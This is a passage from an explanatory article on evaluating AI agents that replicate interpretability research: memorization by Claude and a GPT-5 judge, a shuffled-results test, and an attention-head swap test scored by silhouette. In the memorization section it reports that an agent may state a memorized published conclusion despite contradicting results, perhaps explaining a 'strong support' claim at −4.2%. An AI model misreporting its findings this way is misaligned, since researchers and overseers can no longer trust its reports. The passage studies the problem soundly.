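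Some mismatches pointed to problems with the published explanations. One paper described an attention head in Pythia-160M as attending to the previous token. The agent's experiments didn't consistently show this, so Haklay and colleagues examined the head on 150 examples of general text. The previous token received the most attention in only 42% of cases. A grader that used the published label as the answer key would have marked the agent wrong, even though its doubt was reasonable.

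The label was incomplete, but the 42% doesn't prove it wrong, because the original paper studied the head on one task and the new test used general text. A fair answer key would have to specify whether the claim is "this head attends mostly to the previous token on these prompts" or "this is a previous-token head."

A match can also mislead. When Haklay and colleagues asked Claude about the indirect-object circuit without giving it any experimental results, it listed heads and their functions from memory. GPT-5, the judge, also showed signs of having memorized the circuit. For another circuit, Claude guessed a mechanism similar to the published one without running an experiment. The same problem could affect the AI-written replications in MechEvalAgent's test, which included the indirect-object circuit. An agent that has memorized the published conclusion may report it even when its own results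 contradict it, which could explain the claim of "strong support" at −4.2%.

To test whether Claude used its experimental results at all, Haklay and colleagues mixed them with shuffled ones. Accuracy fell substantially once the shuffled share exceeded 70%, so memory alone can't explain Claude's performance. Below that level, accuracy barely changed. Claude may have relied partly on memory, or it may have found the pattern despite the noise.

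Graders also can't learn much from a final answer about how a researcher reached it. The agent tested its ideas on new kinds of prompts, while the simpler system couldn't revise its first guess, yet both scored similarly when compared with published explanations. This is a good reason to review a replication's plan and code as well as its final grade.

#### Swapping components

Haklay and colleagues suggest a test that needs no published explanation. If two attention heads do the same job, exchanging their weights should barely change the model's output, so the researchers swapped every pair of heads in a circuit and measured how much the predictions changed. They then judged each grouping of heads by its silhouette score, which runs from −1 to 1 and is higher when heads are more similar to those in their own group than to those in other groups.

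Across five circuits, random groupings averaged between −0.28 and −0.18, while the published groupings scored between 0.02 and 0.21. The human explanations therefore reflected some real structure, but the groups were not sharply separated. In a circuit for predicting acronyms, the best of the agent's 15 groupings scored 0.30, compared with 0.16 for the published one. But the agent averaged −0.02, so it wasn't reliably better than the human researchers.

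Groupings that scored higher on the swap test tended to match the published ones more closely in four of the five circuits. In the fifth, the indirect-object circuit in Pythia-160M, there was almost no relationship. Haklay and colleagues present the method as a proof of concept. It can check whether heads belong together but not whether the published account of what they do is correct, since two heads could be interchangeable even if that account were wrong for both.
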